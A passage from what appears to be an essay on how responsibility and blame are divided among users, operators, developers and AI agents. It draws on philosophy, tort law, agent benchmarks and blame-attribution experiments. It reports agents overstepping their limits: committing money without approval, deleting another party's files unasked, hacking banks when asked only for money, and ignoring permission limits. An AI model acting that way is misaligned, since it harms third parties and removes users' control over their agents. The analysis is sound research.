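They first define individual responsibility. An outcome has many features. If Ben gets a job, for instance, it is also true that a man got it. For a person *i*, an action *s* and a feature *A*, let ρᵢ(*A*, *s*) be the probability that *i* will not help to cause *A* by doing *s*, given what *i* believes the others will do. Then *i*, having done *s*, is responsible for *A* if *i* helped to cause it and some alternative action *s′* was safer, meaning that ρᵢ(*A*, *s′*) > ρᵢ(*A*, *s*). They use Porter and colleagues' generous test for whether someone helped to cause something.

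Their theorem uses three further terms:

- A **void** occurs when nobody is responsible for some feature of the outcome. Suppose two friends arrange to meet but forget to say where, and each goes to a different one of two equally likely places. Neither had a better option, so neither is responsible for their failure to meet.
- Responsibility is **fragmented** when the people who bear some responsibility are not all responsible for the same features.
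- A **dictator** is someone who can bring about any of the possible outcomes, whatever the others do.

The theorem is that if a decision procedure has at least three possible outcomes and never produces a void or fragmentation, it has a dictator.

Their example of fragmentation is a hiring committee of only three people. The candidates are Alice and Ben, who are both theorists, and Charlie, an econometrician. The candidate with the most votes wins, and the chair's vote breaks ties. Each member votes for a different candidate, so the chair's choice, Ben, gets the job.

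| Member | Vote | "A theorist got the job" | "A man got the job" | "Ben got the job" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | Ben | Responsible | Responsible | Responsible |
| Second member | Alice | Responsible | Not responsible | Not responsible |
| Third member | Charlie | Not responsible | Responsible | Not responsible |

The second member's vote for Alice did help Ben, because a vote for Charlie would have given Charlie the job. But suppose she had thought the others equally likely to vote for any candidate. Voting for Alice or Charlie would then have given her an 8/9 chance of not helping to cause Ben's appointment, compared with 4/9 for voting for Ben. No option was safer than voting for Alice, so she isn't responsible for Ben's appointment in particular. She is still responsible for the appointment of a theorist, because she could have made sure she didn't help cause that by voting for Charlie.

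Responsibility for the fake complaints could be fragmented similarly. The developer might be responsible for the agent's tendency to invent things, the booking company for publishing the complaints without review, and the owner for the attempt to climb the ratings. Braham and van Hees prefer fragmentation to voids because when someone is always responsible, someone always has a reason to prevent a repeat. But the victim has to compare different kinds of contribution, and each party can argue that its own mattered least.

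Both problems would be avoided if the owner read every post and could rewrite or stop it before publication, because the owner would then be responsible for everything about it. But this would remove much of the reason for using an agent.

The theorem does not strictly apply to a user, an operator and a developer. In Braham and van Hees's model, the participants' choices determine the outcome, whereas an AI agent may respond differently to the same instructions. Their model also assumes that participants know how their choices combine and that all their alternatives are reasonable, but a user often doesn't know what the operator has permitted or how the AI tends to behave. Even where the theorem applies, it shows only that some combination of choices would lead to a void or fragmentation, not that this has happened in any actual incident.

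Developers, operators and users also act in sequence, and Jiang and Naumov (2025) analyse such cases in *Higher-Order Responsibility*. In one of their examples, two factories beside a river each have 20 kilograms of a pollutant, and 15 kilograms will kill the fish. Jiang and Naumov count a factory as responsible only if it could have guaranteed that the fish survived. If the upstream factory dumps its waste first, and the downstream factory sees this and does the same, neither meets that condition. The downstream factory might have polluted even if the upstream one hadn't, and by the time it acted, the river already held enough pollutant to kill the fish.

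But if the upstream factory had held back, the downstream factory could have saved the fish and would have been responsible for killing them. The upstream factory is therefore responsible for the fact that nobody is responsible. Jiang and Naumov call this second-order responsibility. They prove that if *n* participants each act once, in turn and knowing all earlier actions, someone is always responsible at some level up to the *n*th.

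A developer that hides a dangerous tendency from operators resembles the upstream factory, because it leaves the operators unable to prevent the harm and so gives them an excuse. But the responsibility gap in the factory example comes from a very demanding test of responsibility. Braham and van Hees would hold the upstream factory directly responsible for the dead fish, since holding back would have been safer.

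### Shares of blame and shares of damages

According to the law firm Ogletree, Colorado's governor signed *Senate Bill 26-189* on 14 May 2026, replacing the state's 2024 AI Act. The new law applies from 1 January 2027 to important decisions in areas such as jobs, housing, loans and insurance. If software materially influences such a decision and the result is unlawful discrimination, the court must determine how much of the fault belongs to each developer and deployer (roughly, operator).

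Suppose an employer's screening software unlawfully rejects a job applicant, who wins $100,000. If *f* is how seriously each party was at fault, the employer's share is *f*(employer) ÷ [*f*(employer) + *f*(developer)]. With scores of 4 for the employer and 1 for the developer, the employer pays $80,000 and the developer $20,000. If emails then show that the developer knew about the bias and hid it from the employer, the developer's score rises to 4 and each party owes $50,000. The employer now owes $30,000 less, although it was just as careless as before.

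The parties' shares of the damages have to add up to 100% because the applicant lost $100,000 only once, but blame has no fixed total. The emails give the applicant a reason to blame the developer more, but no reason to blame the employer less, unless they also show that the developer misled the employer. A percentage of fault is therefore a way to divide the damages, and a small percentage may only mean that another party behaved even worse.

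How much each party pays can also differ from how much blame it deserves when one of them cannot pay. Under joint and several liability, a victim can collect the whole sum from any one wrongdoer, who must then try to recover the rest from the others. Colorado's new law does not create this right, but it preserves any that already exists. Without the right, an applicant might never receive the share owed by a bankrupt software developer, even though the developer would deserve just as much blame as if it were solvent.

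Other parts of the law match moral judgments more closely. A developer is liable only to the extent that the deployer used the software in a way the developer intended, advertised or otherwise provided for. Contracts that make one party cover another party's liability for discrimination are generally void, so a powerful supplier cannot use its terms of service to pass on the cost of its faults. Using automated software is also no excuse for breaking the law.

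### Tracing harm to the people involved

Before a court can compare faults, it has to find out what each party did. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, proposes finding where the agent departed from its task by using its interaction log, which records its instructions, actions and approvals.

One of Yao's cases is Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a sponsorship. He couldn't afford this, and eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. Yao would first check the log for a connection between the sponsorship and Heyneman's goal. If there is one, the sponsorship was an unauthorised means to an authorised end. Yao compares Heyneman to a client who hires an independent contractor and is generally not liable for how the contractor does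 the work. Liability would tend to fall on whoever let the agent make large commitments without confirmation, though Heyneman would share the fault if he had knowingly given it blanket authority to sign contracts.

If the log shows no such connection, Yao treats the agent like an employee who has abandoned the job for an errand of their own. The user is then not liable, and the developer is strictly liable for a defective design. The test depends on the recorded steps, not on whether the agent intended to serve its employer, so it avoids a problem with applying employment law to AI. Yao applies the test to each step separately, so in MJ Rathbun's case, permission to blog does not automatically cover the attack.

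The comparison with contractors has a weakness. The law can release the client partly because the victim can still sue the contractor, but the victim cannot sue an AI agent. Yao therefore puts the developer or operator in the agent's place, which requires a separate reason to think they were at fault or ought to pay. Logs may also be missing, as they were in Rathbun's case, and Yao would let courts count this against whoever controlled the record-keeping.

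Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose that courts draw a diagram of everyone involved, including the AI agents, with arrows showing who influenced whom. In their example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and it launches other agents that copy protected material on a large scale. A court would use the agents' design and records as evidence about the people behind them. It would examine what the system was built to pursue, what it could predict and what safeguards it had, as stand-ins for intention, foresight and care. It would then rate each arrow as heavy, moderate or light. For example, if an agent had flagged the copying as high-risk in its log, the arrow from whoever ignored the warning would be heavy.

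Using the agent's predictions as evidence of human foresight is reasonable when someone could have read the warning in time. Mukherjee and Chang also want to count knowledge "embedded" in a model's training data, which goes too far. A large language model's training data covers almost every way people can hurt each other, so by this standard its developer could have foreseen almost any harm.

Their ratings are more like blame than damages. The developer and the operator can both have high ratings, and one's rating doesn't lower the other's. A court would still have to convert the ratings into percentages to divide an award.

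## Who could have prevented the harm, and at what cost

To compare how much each party was at fault, a court or anyone else needs to know what each could have done beforehand and how much effort it would have taken. The user can give more detailed instructions. The operator can limit the system's permissions or require confirmation. The developer can train the model to ask about unclear requests, and the system can stop and ask. These precautions take very different amounts of effort, partly because a user has to write a new instruction for each new task, while a developer trains a model once for everybody.

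### Learned Hand's test

The best-known way of weighing a precaution against a risk comes from a shipping accident. In January 1944, a tug's crew and a harbourmaster were rearranging lines between barges in New York Harbor when six barges broke loose. One of them, the *Anna C*, drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge. Two tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but the man in charge of the barge had gone ashore the previous afternoon, so nobody noticed the leak and it sank.

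Learned Hand, in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), wrote that an owner's duty to take precautions depends on three things: the probability of an accident (P), the loss if it happens (L) and the burden of preventing it (B). An owner who skips a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

or in other words if the precaution would have cost less than the expected loss. Hand put no figures on any of these. He thought that the harbour was so crowded and hurried in wartime that the barge's owner should have had someone aboard during working hours, though he added that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison".

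The court divided the losses according to what each party could have prevented. The companies responsible for the tug and the harbourmaster had to pay for all the damage from the collision, because having a man on the barge would not have prevented it. The barge's owner bore a third of the damage from the sinking, because a man on the barge could have called for help. The owner's carelessness reduced what it could recover but did not excuse the people who had set the barges adrift. A user who loses their own files through an agent's bad guess is often in a similar position to the barge's owner.

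### The price of each precaution

Suppose an accountant tells an AI agent to tidy up a shared drive. There is a 1-in-2,000 chance that the agent will delete files worth $100,000, and everyone involved knows roughly what such files are worth. The expected loss is $100,000 ÷ 2,000, or $50 a task. Assume for now that any one of these precautions would prevent the loss completely:

| Party | Precaution | Cost per task | Cheaper than the $50 expected loss? |
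|---|---|---|---|
| User | Specify everything the agent may move, merge or delete | $80 | No |
| Operator | Show the user which files will go and wait for confirmation | $2 | Yes |
| Developer | Train the model to ask when a request is unclear | $0.01 | Yes |

The accountant does not have to write the full specification, because nobody is obliged to spend $80 to avoid an expected loss of $50. The operator and the developer are obliged to take their precautions. One cent per task is a plausible price for training if, say, a developer spends $1 million on it and the model then carries out 100 million tasks. The table has no row for the system because it loses nothing by stopping to ask, though the user spends a little time answering.

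A precaution is worth less when another is already in place. If the trained model asked in time in 90% of the dangerous cases, the expected loss would fall to $5, and the $2 confirmation step would be worth adding only if it prevented more than 40% of that loss. If the model asked in time in 98% of cases, the expected loss would be $1, and the operator could reasonably drop the step. But the operator needs evidence that the model is that reliable. Otherwise, the operator and the developer could each skip a cheap precaution in the hope that the other had taken one.

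The user's precaution also costs less per task when it covers many tasks. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) imagine the head of a research group whose agent handles dozens of emails an hour. If she approved every reply, she would gain nothing by using the agent, and if she only looked at overall patterns, she would discover some harms too late. They propose that she write down rules, values and the conditions under which the agent must hand a decision back to her, then inspect its records and revise what she wrote. If the accountant spent $80 on similar instructions and used them for 100 tasks, they would cost 80 cents a task. Regular users may therefore have a duty to take more thorough precautions than occasional users.

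### Information that only one party has

In a variant of this case, only the accountant knows that the files are the only copy, and could say so for $1. The operator reasonably believes that its customers keep backups and that an accidental deletion costs them about $1,000 in lost time. Given those beliefs, the expected loss is 50 cents a task, so the operator does not owe the $2 confirmation step. The developer still owes the one-cent training. The accountant knows that the expected loss is really $50, so the accountant should have spent the $1.

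In 1989, Ian Ayres and the economist Robert Gertner described a way to make people in the accountant's position speak up. Courts usually fill a gap in a contract with the term most parties would have wanted. Ayres and Gertner pointed out that courts sometimes do better with a *penalty default*, a term the better-informed party would dislike, which gives that party a reason to reveal what it knows and bargain for something else. One of their examples is the English case *Hadley v Baxendale* (1854), in which a carrier delivered a mill's broken crankshaft late and the mill stood idle. The court would not make the carrier pay for the lost profits, because the carrier had not been told that a delay would stop the mill. After that ruling, a miller with a lot at stake had a reason to tell the carrier, who could then take more care or charge more.

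A penalty default for AI agents might make users bear the loss of irreplaceable files they had not mentioned. When the developer has the private information, the default should go against the developer instead. Only the developer is likely to know that its model deletes the wrong files once in 2,000 tasks, so it could have to pay for harm from any such tendency it did not disclose.

This only works if the better-informed party knows about the default. A miller who ships goods regularly can learn the rule, but most users don't know what an agent will assume if they say nothing. An agent can make the default obvious by refusing to delete anything until the user confirms that other copies exist. The penalty for saying nothing is then a short delay, which the user can end by answering.

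Penalty defaults also fail when the user's silence hurts somebody else. The restaurant owner who never mentions honesty loses nothing when the rival loses customers. Only a rule that made the owner pay the rival would give the owner a reason to be clear, and it would also discourage deliberate vagueness.

### Checking afterwards and approving beforehand

The accountant could also let the agent work and check the drive afterwards, but the ratings that Mittal and colleagues collected suggest that this is a poor substitute for taking precautions in advance. Users strongly tended to rate more serious failures as harder to notice, with a correlation of −0.61 between seriousness and ease of noticing, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. They rated taking consequential steps without asking as both serious and hard to notice. Part of this pattern may come from unfamiliarity, since users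 who had not experienced a failure also rated it as more serious.

The same users were fairly tolerant of interruptions. On average, they rated the seriousness of needless requests for permission at 1.93 out of 5, compared with 4.24 for bypassing security controls. The most common change in habits they described after a failure was rewriting their instructions (36%). After an agent had exceeded its authority, they tended to change its permissions.

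People may want an agent to ask before acting even when it does the job well. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw for five everyday tasks. One task was to write and send an email to a professor, and the agent sent it without showing them a draft. On a five-point scale of how much they wanted the agent to ask first, the students averaged 4.65 for the email and between 2.40 and 2.85 for the other tasks. Most of them thought the email was adequate or good. The researchers call this *delegation regret*, meaning that the user accepts the quality of the work but regrets that the agent went ahead without approval.

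One student admitted telling the agent to send the email but still thought it should have paused for a review. The instruction left open only whether to show a draft first. Yet the students wanted little approval for a higher-stakes task, identifying the right file to submit for a grade, because they could check the agent's answer before acting on it. The email was both irreversible and visible to someone else, and the study cannot show which difference mattered more. The students also rated the email as the least successful of the five tasks, so some of their discomfort may have been about its quality.

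If delegation regret is a real cost, the calculation should include it, whether or not the 1-in-2,000 accident happens. An accountant who would pay $3 to see what an agent is about to delete should want a $2 confirmation step even if the agent never makes a mistake.

That step is worth $2 only if people read what they approve. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure from Anthropic that users of its coding agent approve 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests may have deserved approval, but people clicking out of habit could produce the same figure. In the accountant's case, one confirmation pays for itself if it prevents one loss in 25. Twenty confirmations would cost $40 a task, and the accountant would probably read each one less carefully, so the operator should save them for steps that are hard to undo.

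### Whether agents ask

OpenAI and Anthropic already have written rules on when their models should ask. The newest tests show that agents usually guess instead.

Ji and colleagues gave coding agents 2,208 versions of routine maintenance requests, such as deleting old branches of a project. They varied how clearly each request stated the action and the target, and how much damage a mistake could do. By Hand's reasoning, an agent should be much more cautious when the possible damage is larger. But the agents acted in 65.5% of runs when the possible damage was small and in 64.0% when it was large.

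The wording of the target mattered far more. When the agents acted on a precisely named target, they did the right thing and nothing more 67.9% of the time, compared with 8.6% for the vaguest descriptions. Naming the exact folder or database is therefore one of the best precautions a user can take, and it takes much less work than writing a full specification. Operators have some influence too, because the same model asked a question in 31.8% of runs inside one coding program and only 10.5% inside another. These were mostly small models that newer ones have overtaken, and the researchers had turned off confirmation of individual actions.

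Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, removed different kinds of information from 48 tasks and ran them 20,160 times. Agents stayed within the limits on what they were allowed to do in 98.7% of runs when the instructions were complete, and in 4.7% when the instructions left those limits out. Much of this drop comes from the test's design, since an agent can hardly obey a rule that nobody has mentioned, and the researchers had supplied tools that broke the rules. Still, the result shows that users can prevent many violations by stating what is prohibited.

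The agents' questions did little to make up for missing limits on what they were allowed to do. Huang and colleagues estimated the success rate if every agent that asked a question had received complete information. It would have risen from 12.5% to 36.6% where the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2% where the limits were missing. An agent can carry on without knowing what it must leave alone, so it has less reason to ask than one that is stuck because it does not know what to produce.

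Operators cannot stop an agent from acting on ambiguous requests just by telling it to ask first. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a test of 11 models instructed to ask a short question if a request was ambiguous. One request was to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email, but Alice had sent two emails with that subject. On the ambiguous tasks, the models acted before asking in 38.8% of runs, ranging from 20.0% for the best model to 62.2% for the worst.

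When newer models do ask questions, they often don't ask about the information they are missing. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to play users of different ages and backgrounds, who described tasks in their own words and often left out requirements. The nine models tested, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, scored on average 36% lower on task completion than with the original instructions. Only 24% of the agents' 609 questions concerned a requirement the user had omitted, and forcing GPT-6 Astra to ask a question was not enough to restore its performance.

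The way developers measure success may unintentionally discourage agents from asking questions. In 11.2% of the runs that lost points in Li and colleagues' study, the agent had stopped because the user wanted it to, and the original scoring counted this as a failure. Counting only successes can also hide guessing, because a correct guess counts as a success. *EgoUseBench* (2026) includes a review of 78 successful runs in which an agent had to pick out an item from an unclear request. In 69 of them, the agent chose while at least two items still fitted the request, and it had first received an answer to a question in only three.

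A model trained with the method in *CLEAT* (2026) asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions. Across vague and clear instructions together, it correctly decided whether to ask 83.95% of the time. If every question prevented a loss, asking at the 85.6% rate would cut the accountant's expected loss from $50 to $7.20. The test used written instructions rather than live accounts with files to lose, so the benefit in practice is less certain. Still, the result makes it hard for a developer to argue that nobody knows how to train a model to ask.

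### Care and blame

Someone who skips a precaution whose burden is smaller than the harm it would prevent has taken too little care, but how much blame they deserve is a separate question. Assigning blame by how easily each party could have prevented the harm would put most of it on the AI agent, which could have stopped to ask with no effort but may not be capable of deserving blame. Because asking takes the agent so little effort, the developer has a reason to train it to ask.

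Hand's test also leaves out motives and excuses. The careless restaurant owner and the evasive one could both have typed "honestly" for the same few cents, so under the test they were equally careless, although the evasive owner is much more to blame. Suppose the accountant was about to mention that the files were the only copy when a hospital called about their child. Adding that sentence would still have been worth a dollar, but few people would blame the accountant for leaving it out.

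The test compares costs without regard to who bears them. An operator that declines to spend $60 a task to prevent an expected loss of $50 passes the test, even if the $50 loss falls on strangers who gain nothing from the agent. Those strangers could reasonably complain that the operator saved money at their expense. Some losses, such as the damage to Scott Shambaugh's reputation, are also hard to price.

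A person who passes the test can still be responsible in some sense. Baum and colleagues apply Kiener's strict answerability to people who set agents to work, arguing that they had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. On this view, the accountant who sensibly declined to write an $80 specification still owes an explanation to any client whose records disappeared.

Baum and colleagues also distinguish four points at which precautions can fail: when someone writes the instructions, when the system's makers turn them into something the agent can follow, when the agent acts on them, and when someone inspects the results. If the accountant had written that the files were the only copy and the agent had deleted them anyway, the accountant would have taken the one precaution only they could take. The client should then ask the operator why the agent could delete the files without confirmation,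 and the developer why the model ignored the warning.

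## How people assign blame when the AI chose the means

Philosophers who write about AI and blame often appeal to what most people would say about a case. Psychologists have begun to ask people directly, and the answers depend heavily on who else is involved and how much the AI decided for itself.

### A request for money and a hacked bank

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked nearly 700 people in Britain and the United States to judge versions of one story. Henry Brown, an ordinary user of a popular AI system, asks it to "generate money quickly". The AI considers its options and hacks into hundreds of bank accounts, costing the bank and its customers millions of dollars. Brown never mentioned hacking or any other crime, so the hack is an extreme example of a gap-filling choice.

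Participants rated on a scale from 0 to 100 how much blame Brown deserved, and rated the AI on a separate scale. They could therefore give both of them 100, or neither of them anything. In the first study, 50 people gave the AI an average of 78 and Brown 45. The second study, with about 160 people, varied how much Brown left to the AI:

| What Brown did | What the AI decided | Blame for Brown | Blame for the AI |
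|---|---|---|---|
| Told the AI to make money by hacking the bank | How to carry out the hack | 87 | 47 |
| Told the AI to make money quickly | To hack the bank | 50 | 74 |
| Told the AI about his political plans and his wish to fund a campaign | To seek money and influence, and to hack the bank | 49 | 73 |

Brown's blame fell by 37 points and the AI's rose by 27 when he left the method to the AI. The wording may explain some of this. The story called Brown "a malicious user" in the version where he ordered the hack, and stressed that the AI "took the initiative" and decided "autonomously" in the version where he didn't. Real incidents seldom include such a clear statement of who decided what.

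In the last row, Brown asked for nothing, yet people blamed him as much as when he had asked for money. It is therefore hard to read his 50 points in the middle row as blame for giving a vague instruction. People may have blamed him because his conversation led the AI to act. Individual ratings of Brown also ranged widely around 50, so the averages hide a lot of disagreement. Carro and Lagnado never varied what Brown suspected the AI might do, so their results can't show whether people would judge a careless user differently from an evasive one who hoped the AI would cheat.

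### The same act by a human and by an AI

In the third study, the AI gave the instruction and Brown did the hacking. In one version the AI told him to hack the bank. In the other it told him only to make money quickly, and he chose the method. Comparing these ratings with those from the second study shows how much it matters whether a human or an AI does the same thing:

| Act | Blame if a human did it | Blame if an AI did it |
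|---|---|---|
| Ordering the hack | 87 | 57 |
| Carrying out an order to hack | 87 | 47 |
| Asking only for money | 50 | 26 |
| Choosing to hack when asked only for money | 94 | 74 |

People blamed the human more than the AI in every row. The gap was largest for obeying an order, at 40 points. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI as less able to refuse. A human who agrees to rob a bank could have said no, so agreeing suggests that he shares the aim. An AI that complies may seem to be doing what its user made it do.

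The gap was smallest when the hacker had chosen the method, which fits this explanation because nobody had told the AI to hack anything. Even then, participants assigned the AI 20 points less blame than a human who made the same choice, though they blamed it more than the user who had set it to work.

### A negligent developer and a divided AI

The fourth study added the AI's developer. In the version where Brown asks only for money, the developer had skipped security tests that experts said could have revealed the problem. Brown also went grocery shopping and left the AI unsupervised, although the developer expected users to watch it. On average, participants gave the developer 82, the AI 68 and Brown 36. (One sentence in Carro and Lagnado's discussion could be taken to mean that the AI came out worst, but their figures put the developer 14 points ahead.)

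In the version where Brown orders the hack, the developer knew from testing that the AI could suggest attacks on banks but released it anyway to beat its competitors. The blame ratings were 88 for Brown, 78 for the developer and 49 for the AI.

Participants blamed the developer that had ignored a warning about as much as the one that had never run the tests, although they rated the first better able to foresee the outcome (81 against 62). They seem to agree that a developer can't reduce its blame by avoiding the tests, but Brown's behaviour also differed between the two versions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of avoiding them.

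Participants blamed Brown 14 points less for the vague request than in the study without a developer, even though he had now also done wrong by leaving the AI alone. Carro and Lagnado conclude that adding a human to the story reduces the blame for other humans but not for the AI. The evidence for that contrast is weak. The drop for Brown was barely statistically significant, the AI's rating also fell by about five points, and the two changes did not differ reliably.

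The fifth study described the AI as two parts: a language model, which interpreted the request and planned the steps, and an "agentic tool", which had access to the necessary resources and carried the steps out. When Brown had asked only for money, participants gave the language model a blame rating of 70, the tool 79 and Brown 28. He got 50 in the second study for doing the same thing, so describing the software in more detail removed nearly half of his blame. When he had ordered the hack, the division made little difference, and he got 93.

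This should worry anyone who has to judge a real case. Most agents consist of a model and tools, often from different companies, so a lawyer can describe them to a jury as one system or as several. If the fifth study's result holds in court, a user who gave a vague instruction would receive less blame when the agent is described as several systems.

### Mock jurors and blame leakage

Courts can't order an AI system to pay, so jurors who blame one have to decide what to do with that blame. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this in November with 199 Americans acting as mock jurors. Each judged two of four stories in which someone lost $100,000:

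- **Fake kidnapping:** A fan clones an influencer's voice, and a scammer uses one of the fan's recordings to extort money from her husband.
- **Weight-loss plan:** A man with a kidney condition follows a friend's advice to fast on top of an AI-written diet, ignoring the AI's warning to see a doctor.
- **Leaked manuscript:** An editor uploads a novelist's unpublished book to an AI system, which trains on it and later reproduces long passages for strangers.
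- **Data loss:** A restaurant owner asks an AI agent to fix a slow website. The agent finds the server full, assumes that delivery records more than a week old are useless, and deletes them without asking. Most of the files belong to a shop that shares the server.

The data loss came from an ordinary gap-filling choice, in which the AI received a short request and made a plausible guess that turned out badly. The shopkeeper was also partly at fault, having set up the shared account, left the files unlabelled and ignored two emails recommending backups. In all four stories, one company had both developed and deployed the AI.

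The researchers first taught the jurors that someone is at fault only if they failed to take reasonable care, the harm would probably not have happened otherwise, and that kind of harm was foreseeable. Jurors then divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company, the user and the AI. They divided it again after learning that an AI system is not a legal person and can't bear any of the fault. Finally, they learned how their percentages would translate into money and could change them again.

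In the first phase, 36% of the jurors who passed the attention checks assigned some fault to the AI in at least one of their two stories. Jurors assigned it some fault in 37% of judgments about the data loss but only 10% of those about the weight-loss plan, where the AI's advice had been safe. One juror gave the AI 65% of the fault for the data loss because "it deleted important business data without checking with anyone first". Another gave it 35%, reasoning that it could delete files only if the company's settings allowed it.

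Nguyen and colleagues use the term *blame leakage* for what happens when the AI's share goes to the victim or the user instead of the company. One juror's figures for the leaked manuscript show how it works:

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The juror's first answer | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| If the company took over the AI's share | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| If the other shares grew in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
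| The juror's second answer | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Removing the AI left 15 points to reassign. The juror added 15 to the novelist's share and 10 to the editor's, and took 10 from the company's. If a victim's own fault reduces the award, the novelist would recover $75,000, compared with $90,000 if the company had taken on the AI's share. If each defendant also pays only its own share and the editor has no money, the novelist would get $30,000, compared with $55,000 if the company had taken on the AI's share.

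This juror's blame leaked by any reasonable standard, but in other cases the answer depends on which standard is used. A second juror started with the same four figures and ended with 12%, 47% and 41%, which are the shares the remaining parties would have if each had grown in proportion. That counts as leakage if the company should have taken all of the AI's 15 points, but not if jurors were only expected to keep the remaining parties in the same ratio. Among the judgments that had blamed the AI, 73% showed leakage by the first standard and 27% by the second.

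The 73% figure therefore depends on the moral assumption that a company should bear all the blame for what its AI does. One juror in the weight-loss story accepted that view, writing, "If a machine cannot be held accountable, then its creator should bear the burden." Nguyen and colleagues present legal arguments for it without committing to it. The 27% figure is better evidence that people actively turn against victims and users, because it excludes jurors who merely scaled up their earlier answers.

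Both figures also reflect the requirement that shares add up to 100%. A juror who thought that 15% of the fault belonged to the AI and to nobody else had no way to say so in the second phase. This makes the experiment a poor measure of whom the jurors thought blameworthy, though no less useful for predicting trials, since real verdict forms often have the same requirement. The researchers also wrote every story so that the victim was partly at fault. Jurors would probably be less likely to shift blame to someone like Scott Shambaugh or the rival restaurant, who had done nothing careless.

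Learning about the money changed few verdicts. Some of the rules had a threshold. Under one, for example, a company with at least 51% of the fault may have to pay everything the victim is owed. Jurors who learned about such a rule moved their assessment of fault across its threshold in only 10 of 258 judgments. One juror raised the company's fault from 10% to exactly 51%, saying the company might have led the editor to think the manuscript was safe, which the story never mentioned.

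Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for companies and users who deploy or use generative AI carelessly. In the novelist's case, the company could then have to pay the full $75,000 if the editor had no money. But the novelist would still be $15,000 worse off, because the proposal cannot change how much blame shifts to the victim.

### Why earlier studies disagree

Earlier experiments seem to conflict on whether people treat machines leniently, partly because the researchers compared different things. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, told 513 people about a farm where Jarvis, described as a human employee, a company or a robot, uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. When people fell ill, participants blamed the robot less than the human or the company, although they judged its action about equally wrong. This agrees with Carro and Lagnado's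 role-swap study, in which an AI got less blame than a human for the same act. It is also compatible with the AI getting more blame than its user, because the user did something different.

Stuart and Kneer also found that participants blamed the robot less when its pollution made people ill than when heavy rain prevented any harm. They suspect that once someone gets hurt, people look for a human who is really responsible.

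Studies of automated cars have found that people blame the machine more in some situations and less in others. Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, found that people blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers, however difficult the situation was. Awad and Levine (2020) studied cars in which a human and a machine share control. When only one of them made a mistake, people blamed that one more, whether it was the human or the machine. When both did, people blamed the machine less. A machine that was driving when both failed got an average rating of 57 for blame and causal responsibility if its backup was a human, and 68 if its backup was another machine. Having a human backup thus reduced the blame on the machine, much as in Elish's moral crumple zone. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (2022) reports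 that people blame such drivers even for crashes they could not reasonably have avoided.

Blame also depends on whether the story explains who made the decision. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 1,801 people about mistakes by a two-member team handling bank loans, such as discriminating against applicants. The stories didn't say which member was at fault. Participants held a human 7 to 14 points more responsible, out of 100, when their teammate was an AI than when it was another human, even when participants imagined themselves as the human. The explanation that best fitted the data was that people thought the AI had less autonomy.

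The same assumption can explain both this result and Carro and Lagnado's, which looks like its opposite. People assume that the human was in charge when they aren't told who chose the harmful act, but they blame an AI heavily when they are told that it did. After a real incident with missing logs, such as MJ Rathbun's, the public is closer to the position of people who haven't been told.

In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) tested cases where a human and a machine each acted independently. Across three studies with 628 people, participants blamed whichever one had broken a norm, human or machine. *Cause and Blame Attribution to AI and Human Agents*, by Qiao, Belkin and Lagnado, compared AI therapists with human ones. Carro and Lagnado report that the two got roughly similar ratings for cause and blame. An AI therapist or an independent military system may seem to have a job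 of its own, unlike a junior member of a loan team.

How much responsibility people assign to an AI depends partly on the response scale. In *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024), 180 people divided responsibility for moral violations based on real incidents, such as a photo app labelling Black men as gorillas. The shares had to total 100%, and the AI got about 8%, the programmers 40%, the company 35% and the government 17%. In Carro and Lagnado's story with the negligent developer, the AI scored 68 out of 100, but the ratings did not have to add up to 100. Converted into shares of a total, they would be about 44% for the developer, 37% for the AI and 19% for the user. The AI's share would still be more than four times as large as in Joo's study, probably because an AI that hacks a bank on its own initiative seems much more like it is making a decision than one that mislabels a photo.

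People who saw more of a mind in the AI blamed it more. When Joo gave an AI a name, a dog and a favourite film, people blamed it more. Nguyen and colleagues found at most a weak link between perceived mind and blame, but they asked jurors about the AI systems they used in daily life, not the one in the story.

### What experiments on blame can settle

These experiments are most useful for predicting reactions. Awad and Levine warn that juries may be too lenient towards the machine's part in a crash, and suggest that national rules, not jury verdicts, should set safety standards for cars with shared control. The blame leakage results raise a similar concern about victims and users. Such predictions are still rough. Nguyen and colleagues' mock jurors all had university degrees and answered an online survey alone, whereas real jurors hear evidence for days and argue with each other.

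Stuart and Kneer found that blame depended far more on whether Jarvis knew about the pollution than on what Jarvis was, which suggests that people ordinarily treat knowledge as a condition of responsibility and apply that condition to machines too. Nguyen and colleagues ranked each party by whether it had caused the harm, had a duty to prevent it and could have done so. In 84% of the comparisons between parties of different ranks, the higher-ranked one got at least as much fault, compared with 58% when the jurors' figures were shuffled at random. But parties that matched on all three criteria got shares within 10 points of each other only 37% of the time, so these criteria predict who gets more blame much better than they predict how much.

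Other results fit no sensible theory of blame. If blame depends on what a person did, knew and controlled, Brown's blame should not drop from 50 to 28 because someone described the AI as two parts. People also sometimes treat blame as a fixed amount to share out. In Meier and colleagues' third study, blaming one agent more meant blaming the other less.

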